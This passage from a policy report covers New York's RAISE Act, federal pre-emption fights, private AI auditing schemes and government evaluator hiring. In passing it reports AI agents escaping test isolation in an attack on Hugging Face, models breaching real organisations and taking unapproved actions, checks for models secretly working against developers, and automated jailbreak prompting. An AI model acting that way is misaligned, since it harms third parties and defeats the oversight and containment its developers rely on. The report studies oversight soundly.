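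The attack on Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, shows how much this definition matters. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July, but California's SB 53 was, and its definition is nearly the same. OpenAI could argue that escaping isolation during a test is different from deceiving the developer, and that nobody was hurt. California keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell whether OpenAI filed a report.

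New York's law applies to models inside the companies that build them, where the EU's powers are doubtful. It covers models a company develops in New York as well as those it sells there. Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

### An office with a deputy director

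The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services and reports to its superintendent. The department supervises New York's banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. Its staff know how to read compliance documents and question companies about them, but AI safety frameworks do not yet have conventions like those that banks' financial statements follow.

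DIGIT can adopt rules to carry out the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This is an important difference from California, because New York officials can clarify a duty without waiting for the legislature. The Act also lets DIGIT accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law, if Congress passes one.

The state budget set aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* on the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. If the figure is right, the state has budgeted about as much as Congress gave the federal testing centre. The Act requires large developers to pay the office's operating costs in proportional shares, so taxpayers should not have to provide all the money. If six companies split $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $1.7 million.

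DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, arrived nine months after Hochul signed the Act and about three months before it takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. He is deputy director, and reports of his appointment named no director. Staff from elsewhere in the department had already started the work, and the governor promised more full-time hires "in the coming weeks and months", according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state has not said how large the office will be.

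In November New York opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January. After that date, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly lists a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing in the Act makes registration depend on the model's safety. China's officials turned a filing requirement into a real licence, but New York's would have trouble doing the same because a developer could take them to court.

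The attorney general, Letitia James, brings the lawsuits. On 17 November she announced a unit led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office, to enforce the Act, investigate harms and provide technical expertise for other cases. New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor could not simply order James to drop a case. The penalties may be too small to worry the developers, though. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, about forty minutes of revenue at OpenAI's August 2026 sales rate.

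A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. Hochul launched the centre in November, and 80 researchers there are to test AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, gave $30 million, and the state university system added $25 million (New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*). But the Act's reporting duties give neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to test an unreleased model, so the researchers will have to ask for access, as Britain's institute does.

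The public will learn little from DIGIT at first. Incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from New York's public records law, and the office's first annual report is due in 2028. That report must combine and anonymise the incidents, which will remove much of the useful detail when only a handful of companies are reporting.

The Act has not yet taken effect, but there are already proposals to strengthen it. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes one that would give regulators more authority over model development, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit developers' computing power. Hochul has said the state could also look into a "kill switch" for AI systems.

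### How Washington has tried to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. An attempt to add a freeze to that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

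President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflicted with his "minimally burdensome" national policy. A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, though news reports often describe the order as a ban on state AI laws. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state had broken the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

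The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June the administration's effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The threat was still well chosen, because losing even a small part of its broadband money could cost New York more than the office does. The federal government had originally allotted the state about $665 million, more than sixty times the reported RAISE budget.

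In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws it viewed as too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that the plan also covered child safety and electricity prices, which worry members of both parties.

The most serious attempt came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors twice a year and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into eleven bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte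 hoped for a committee hearing in November.

Trahan's later rewrite would override only weaker state laws, and the midterm elections also strengthened the states' position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won control of six more state governments, which could pass their own AI laws.

### Hiring for an office Congress might close

An engineer deciding whether to join DIGIT has to consider that Congress could remove most of its work within a year or two. DIGIT could also lose its income, because a federal law that cancelled the developers' duties would probably cancel their payments to DIGIT too. The Federal Radio Commission, whose licensing powers were temporary, faced similar uncertainty.

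There is little direct evidence that the threat has slowed New York's recruitment. State hiring is ordinarily slow, and the legislature settled the Act's final text only in March. StateScoop reports that in a national survey of state officials who manage government use of AI, 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Those officials do not regulate developers, so Congress is not threatening their jobs.

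New York has also partly protected itself. DIGIT's planned remit covers digital safety generally, and frontier developers are only its first task, according to the New York Governor's Office's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. James's unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images. Both could therefore still have work for their lawyers if Congress overrode the RAISE Act. Specialists in testing frontier models would have less reason to stay, which may push the state towards hiring generalists. California has built so little that it has less to lose from a federal override.

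### One national rule or several state ones

Supporters of a national rule point out that developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Compliance teams would also prefer one set of deadlines, since New York allows 72 hours to report most incidents and California allows 15 days. Illinois also requires outside audits from January.

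This patchwork is still small. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result. The June draft in Congress used the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the two states. A developer that already reports to New York within 72 hours should have no trouble meeting California's deadline.

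The shortage of specialists is a better argument for national oversight. If ten states each needed people who could judge a frontier model, they would compete for them with each other and with the developers. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the June draft would have given the federal testing centre $100 million a year, nearly ten times what New York has reportedly budgeted. A federal centre can also work with classified information about weapons, which a state office would struggle to obtain.

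But Congress has not passed any of this. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. In December 2026, the only frontier safety duties in American law came from states. A freeze on state laws without federal duties to replace them would have left the country with voluntary testing and any action the Federal Trade Commission could take after the fact.

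Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that pre-emption gets harder with delay, as more states pass different laws. Trahan's revised bill would avoid part of that conflict with states by setting a national minimum. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour deadline, and DIGIT would still have reports to read. The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York's deadline might have disappeared before DIGIT had received many reports.

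## Private auditors in place of government inspectors

New York is trying to hire people who can judge a developer's safety plan. Illinois put nearly the same duties into law in July 2026, but it will make the largest developers pay private auditors to judge their plans. California has begun to set standards for such auditors, and in September six technology companies promised the White House that they would hire some. These schemes appeal to governments short of experts because the developers bear most of the cost, but they also let each developer choose its own auditor.

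### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed an ambitious version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their plan, a government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them but can choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and develops ways to check its clients, such as monitoring hardware or risk assessments. Officials oversee the private regulators and can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients don't achieve the required results.

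Clark and Hadfield wanted private regulators to compete on cost and method, but not on how well they achieved the public goal. For example, a government might require delivery robots to injure fewer than one person per million trips. One private regulator might impose a speed limit, while another might insist on remote supervisors. The robot company would pick the regulator that suited it better, and officials would only have to count injuries.

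Judging a private regulator by its results is harder with frontier models because the worst harms are rare. A year without a catastrophe might mean that the regulator did its job, or that it was lucky. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which would take the specialists the scheme was meant to save them from hiring. Clark and Hadfield concede in *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since revised) that such markets won't work in all circumstances, but they still urge governments to make room for them quickly.

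Some supporters of the idea have a stake in it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry before he proposed a market in AI testing companies in 2024. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

### Four American schemes

The American schemes of 2026 are more modest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from January 2028. California has two new laws, both signed on 9 September. SB 813 (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires AI auditors to register.

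On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

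| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The company may pay, but not according to the result | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The accord sets no rule | The contract decides |
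| What the auditor may see | Whatever the company agrees to show | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | The accord sets no rule | At OpenAI, some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Who reads the findings | The company; the state receives yearly reports on an approved auditor's methods | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | A committee of the developer's board | The developer, and the public if the evaluator publishes |
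| What follows a bad finding | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider the audit | The attorney general can sue over the violation itself | The board committee is supposed to have the fault repaired | The developer decides |

#### Illinois

Of these governments, only Illinois requires audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible new phase of AI regulation and compares it with the third-party audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

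The Act limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which leaves out the separate duty to report incidents to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on the developer's obligations under the whole Act. The auditor has a right to see materials, but the Act does not mention a right to test the model. A developer could get a clean report by faithfully following a weak safety plan.

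If an auditor finds that a developer released a model without a test its own plan required, the auditor describes the lapse, records the developer's reasons and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may black out trade secrets and security details in the copy. The attorney general can then sue the developer for breaking its own plan, with the same maximum penalties as in New York, but the model stays on sale.

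State officials may also have to work from the redacted copy. The Act lets them ask for the report "with redactions", yet it exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests. The drafters seem to have expected officials to see the full text sometimes, but gave them no clear right to demand it.

#### California

California's SB 813 provides for state-approved organisations to audit AI developers, but developers do not have to hire one to operate in the state. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these organisations and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

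The law gives developers one incentive to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that an auditor checked the system against one of the state's standards, though this does not settle the case. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill still created a state commission to run the scheme in January 2026. Legislators later dropped the commission.

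California's AB 1405 applies to audits that check compliance with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. The state can investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client while the audit is under way. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the client for twelve months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor could apply as soon as the audit ends. Illinois's first audits are due to begin a year before California's register has to open.

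#### The accord

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they should check against are settled.

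The accord's most useful provision may be the board committee, because directors can stop a launch. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI's governance, calls this encouraging but complains that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Neither the British institute nor the American testing centre has comparable power. But the directors work for the company, and if the committee hears only from auditors the managers like, it may not learn enough to use its authority.

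#### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI's embedded evaluators probably get the best access of any outsiders in these schemes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developer, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

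Depending on the task, evaluators may also talk to the engineers who built the system and ask why a test was dropped, which is hard to learn from documents. They need the company's permission for this access. OpenAI has promised public reports, but whether an evaluator can publish over the company's objection depends on the terms of its contract.

OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful about what evaluators write down, because a frank outside report could become evidence in a lawsuit. California sued the company in the same week, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

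### When the audited company pays

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, and decided to keep it. Its fees might reach $100 million a year, according to an internal email. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron questions after Enron complained. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for years. It went bankrupt the next month, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

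Illinois and California both forbid a fee that depends on the auditor's findings, but neither rule removes an auditor's fear of losing future business. Arthur Andersen's audit fee didn't depend on its findings either, yet its partners could see that a stubborn auditor might lose both next year's contract and the consulting work. The Illinois Act also has no specific provision on auditors that sell a developer other services.

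Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to independent directors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the lead partners change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it does not depend on audit firms for money.

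These reforms helped expose bad audits but did not end them. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. That figure overstates the problem across the industry, because the board picks many audits that look risky. Still, after two decades of inspection, careless work was common enough that a state should not take an AI auditor's signature on trust.

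Congress considered a stronger remedy for credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken that would have had a public board assign an agency to rate each new complex security. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, never set up the system.

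The best evidence that assigning auditors to firms works comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with nearly 500 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

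The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. AI auditors would also be harder to check than pollution auditors, whose readings a second team can test by measuring the same chimney again. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer.

A pooled fee would be fairly easy to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so legislators could collect audit fees the same way and let the state choose the auditor. Random assignment is less promising while there are so few evaluators, and a developer would reasonably worry about showing its most valuable secrets to a firm it had not vetted. The state could instead choose from a short list of approved firms and limit how many years each may audit the same developer.

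### Too few evaluators, and some mistakes

The same few testers keep appearing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. They had access to early versions of its o3 model and the version it planned to launch. OpenAI listed METR and Apollo Research again in 2026. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, has also worked for Anthropic.

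A short list of auditors makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. The Illinois Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor in which it has a financial interest, so Anthropic could not use Goodfire for its statutory audit while holding that stake. METR has avoided part of the problem by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

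These groups need more than money to measure the newest models. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, just as the strongest models were reaching that level. METR needs harder tasks, which take time to write and try out on people. OpenAI commissioned outside tests of GPT-5 on subjects as different as hacking, deception and planning laboratory experiments, and few organisations could cover them all.

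Large compliance firms could supply more people. They know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires, and the Act lets them contract the AI specialists they lack. Two people in that business have called for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the White House accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both sell audits and would profit from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, but Andersen's history supports their argument. A developer that can choose any auditor has reason to prefer a cheap, lenient one.

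The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. A register without standards could make a poor auditor look respectable. SB 813 partly answers this objection by requiring the state to publish criteria a year before registration becomes compulsory, but the criteria apply only to auditors that seek the state's approval.

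Evaluators can also cause harm. Some of the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models breached real organisations were done with Irregular. Many people would have trusted Irregular to check a developer's safety, and its client had a strong safety reputation, yet the tests still failed at basic containment. Sharing the work may have made the mistake more likely, since each side could assume the other had checked the connection. Britain's institute also had trouble with agents taking unapproved actions, so private ownership was not the main cause. But a public body answers to a minister and to Parliament, while a private evaluator will answer mainly to its customers until California's register opens.

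### A bridge to a regulator, or a replacement for one

The case for using private auditors as a stopgap rests mostly on their speed. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack, describing how the agents had communicated and what seemed to have motivated them. The European Commission sent its first known formal questions about the incidents in November.

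METR could work so fast because OpenAI gave it access after the attack. The company was under heavy public pressure and had good reason to invite a respected outsider. A developer whose accident had drawn less attention might not disclose it. The investigation is good evidence that private evaluators can do the work, but weaker evidence that they can get access when a developer would prefer to keep them out.

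As an interim measure, private audits would also need to lead to public regulation. They could leave a future regulator with tested methods, standard contracts and people who have examined several developers from the inside. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A legislature that wanted to do so could start from California's list of approved auditors and require developers to use one of them. Illinois requires developers to use an auditor but has no such list.

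But the same audits give opponents of a regulator the new argument that somebody is already checking. Baker Botts reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, preferring what the president calls "tremendous self-policing". Audit firms will also recruit specialists that a regulator would need, and can probably pay them more.

Britain's voluntary fertility authority helped lead to a statutory regulator partly because it wanted one to replace it. Audit firms have no such motive. They will probably lobby for more compulsory audits, and perhaps for inspection of their competitors, but not for a public laboratory that would take their work.

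In American finance, private auditors work alongside a public regulator rather than replacing it. The SEC was nearly seventy years old when Enron failed, and it could already suspend trading in a company's shares or make the company correct its accounts. Enron's auditor, Andersen, still missed the fraud, but once it came to light the SEC had the staff to investigate and the power to act. In Illinois in 2028, an auditor who finds a dangerous model will be able to recommend improvements, and the attorney general may be able to sue, but no state official will be able to take the model off the market.

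## Expertise: pay, staff turnover and shared work

Developers, audit firms and governments all want to hire the few people who can work out what a frontier model can do, and developers pay the most. A public body has to attract these people with something other than money, or borrow them.

### What the jobs pay

Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have advertised similar research jobs in London. In December 2025 the institute offered £65,000 to £145,000 for someone to study unintended behaviour in models, according to a job board's copy of its advertisement, *Research Scientist CAST Propensity*. A more general post, *Research Scientist, AISI*, offered £85,000 to £135,000 the following spring. Early in 2026 Anthropic was offering researchers £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares in the company, to test whether its safety techniques would hold against a model that tried to defeat them.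 Anthropic's lowest figure was 72% above the institute's highest.

The American centre has an office in downtown San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so some of its staff work in the same city as the companies most likely to hire them away. In February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 for a post at the centre, nearly the same as the range for a research scientist in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* two months earlier. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* listed $320,000 to $850,000 for an engineer in San Francisco who would build and test autonomous systems.

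The EU AI Office plans to hire its next technology specialists as contract staff. Their basic pay will be €4,449 to €9,335 a month, or about €53,000 to €112,000 a year (Official Journal of the European Union, *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions*, 2025). EU employees pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, and many get allowances for living abroad or having children. *The AI Office is hiring* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) put example take-home pay at about €4,180 a month for someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels and lived with a partner, and about €6,170 for someone with more than five years' experience and two small children. The European Commission (2025) has also advertised a temporary post on a better scale, which reaches nearly €200,000 a year before tax at the top of the advertised grades.

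These ranges mix junior and senior people, and Anthropic may pay more than most developers. They also leave out shares, which in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. But in London and San Francisco the public and private ranges don't overlap, so a specialist who could get either job probably gives up more than half their income to work for the government.

### Two hours of revenue

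Anthropic said in May 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, or about $5.4 million an hour. The American centre's yearly budget of about $10 million is less than two hours of that revenue. The British institute gets about eight times as much as the American centre, according to an Associated Press estimate carried by WSOC-TV, which is roughly 15 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Hiring away a testing body's entire staff would cost a developer very little relative to its revenue. If the American centre employed fifty specialists and Anthropic offered each of them $400,000 a year more, the raises would cost $20 million a year, which is twice the centre's budget but less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

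A testing body's budget is better judged by what it buys than by comparison with the industry's revenue. If one specialist costs $200,000 a year with benefits, $10 million would pay for fifty people for a year and leave nothing for computing. Developers spend much of their revenue on computers, but evaluators can examine a model without paying to train one, so their budget doesn't have to grow as fast as the industry's sales.

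### Why people take the jobs, and why some posts stay empty

Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who went to Harvard, chose Britain's AI Security Institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. At 25 he was leading its red team, which attacks the safeguards of models from several companies, whereas a developer's red team works mainly on its own company's products. The institute also offers influence, telling applicants in *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job notice with a September 2026 deadline, that it has "direct lines" to the prime minister's office.

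The AI Office's new contract posts are open only to EU citizens, so Davies could not have taken the same job in Brussels. Similarly, the American centre hires only US citizens. These rules have a security purpose, at least in the American case, but they shrink an already small pool of candidates.

Government jobs often make up for lower pay with security, but the American posts offer less security than one might expect. Under a NIST notice for a biology evaluator, the successful candidate may have to serve a trial year, and then loses the job unless officials certify in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. In the same notice, NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" as grounds for hiring without the usual ranking of applicants. Yet at the end of September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST. The small budget and the confusion over who runs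 the centre seem likelier reasons for this than a shortage of candidates, which can't explain a lack of openings.

The AI Office has had more trouble hiring leaders than other staff. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but its safety unit had no head until December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the post had been vacant since the Office was set up in June 2024. The new head, Delescluse, has two decades of experience in digital policy, which should help him get decisions through the Commission, though policy work requires different skills from testing models.

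The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in 2027 if the budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). That would be a large increase. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had 140 staff earlier in 2026, about 40 of them in its safety unit. But some of the new staff will be lawyers, paralegals and administrators. Contracts initially last one year and can run for at most six. An evaluator who joins in 2027 will therefore have to leave or win a different kind of post by 2033, probably when they are most useful.

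### From developers to government and back

Several of the best-known people in these bodies came from developers. In 2024 the American centre made Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, its head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute. Within three months of its founding, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at frontier developers, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. In Brussels, Simon Möller came to the safety unit from Google. Public bodies also recruit from each other. Transformer reports that Friederike Grosse-Holz came to Brussels from the British institute.

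Staff hired from AI developers know how a company trains and tests a model, so they know which records to ask for and which answers to doubt. They may also bring a developer's ideas about which dangers matter, and they may still own shares in the company they left. NIST requires its biology evaluators to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after.

Others have moved from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford later joined it from British politics. A developer that hires an evaluator may run better tests, because it gains someone who knows what a good test looks like. The prospect of such a job can also draw people into public service who would never otherwise consider it. But officials may go easy on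 a company they hope to join.

None of these bodies is known to publish figures on where its staff go, so the best systematic evidence comes from other agencies, and it is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who had worked on the Securities and Exchange Commission's accounting cases. Their results suggested that, on the whole, the hope of a private job made the lawyers more aggressive, presumably to show their skill.

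I think the patent study is the better guide to AI testing. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning cases in public, but AI evaluators give most of their findings to developers in private. Publishing more evaluations would give researchers more reason to find faults, since they could build a reputation by doing so.

Cooling-off rules limit what officials may do after they leave. In Britain, former ministers and the most senior civil servants must seek advice on new jobs for two years, and normally may not lobby the government during that time. People who leave an EU institution must report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid one that conflicts with their recent work. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled themselves. It also bars senior officials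 from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave.

Most of these rules cover lobbying and conflicts of interest, so they fit former ministers better than former evaluators. An evaluator who knows a testing body's private test questions could join a developer's safety team and never contact the government again. They would still have a duty of confidentiality, but they would remember how the tests worked and could help a model pass them without revealing any questions. Testing bodies therefore have a reason to replace their tests regularly, besides the need to make them harder.

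### Borrowed experts, automated attacks and computers

The British institute draws some of its people from the intelligence agencies, The Indian Express reports. Such moves can be secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another. The American centre can take guest researchers, who work there without joining its permanent staff, and collaborate with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These arrangements avoid a long recruitment process and a permanent salary, but the visitors eventually leave and take what they have learned with them.

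The AI Office relies more on committees and contractors. The 60 experts on its scientific panel serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Office can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered that agency access to its Mythos model before the Office had the power to demand access. The Office may therefore learn about some models from colleagues without building a laboratory for every subject.

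Software can help a small staff do more. The Indian Express describes four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When direct questions failed, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until one worked. Someone with a background in biology still has to judge whether the answer would help an attacker, and that is the part of the job governments struggle to recruit for.

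Testing also takes computing power, because evaluators have to run an agent through the same task many times to estimate how often it goes wrong. When the developer hosts the model, most of this computation runs on the developer's machines. For an open-weight model, the testing body needs its own machines.

Studying open models is worth the expense. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese open-weight models, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A government with computers and trained staff can therefore study hacking abilities close to those of the best models without an agreement with any developer, though not before the best models reach customers.

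### An international network, mostly for methods

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

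The network lets members share skills that one institute could hardly afford to keep on its own staff, such as fluency in Telugu and Kiswahili. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and some were jailbreaks. Both another AI model and human reviewers scored the answers.

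The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the pattern varied with the type of harm. A developer that tests its model only in English could miss weaknesses in other languages. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which is a warning for understaffed bodies that hope to use AI to grade their tests. Participants concluded that future tests would need translations suited to the local culture, more careful instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidance for the human reviewers.

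Members could run this exercise together because both models were open-weight. Unreleased models are much harder to share because a developer gives access to a particular government, usually on confidential terms. The White House's September request about British testing showed that governments may not want to share either. Companies may also be cautious because the EU is a member, and its AI Office can now fine developers whose models the other institutes test by consent. A developer might reasonably ask the British institute what it passes on to the AI Office.

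### The UN's scientific panel

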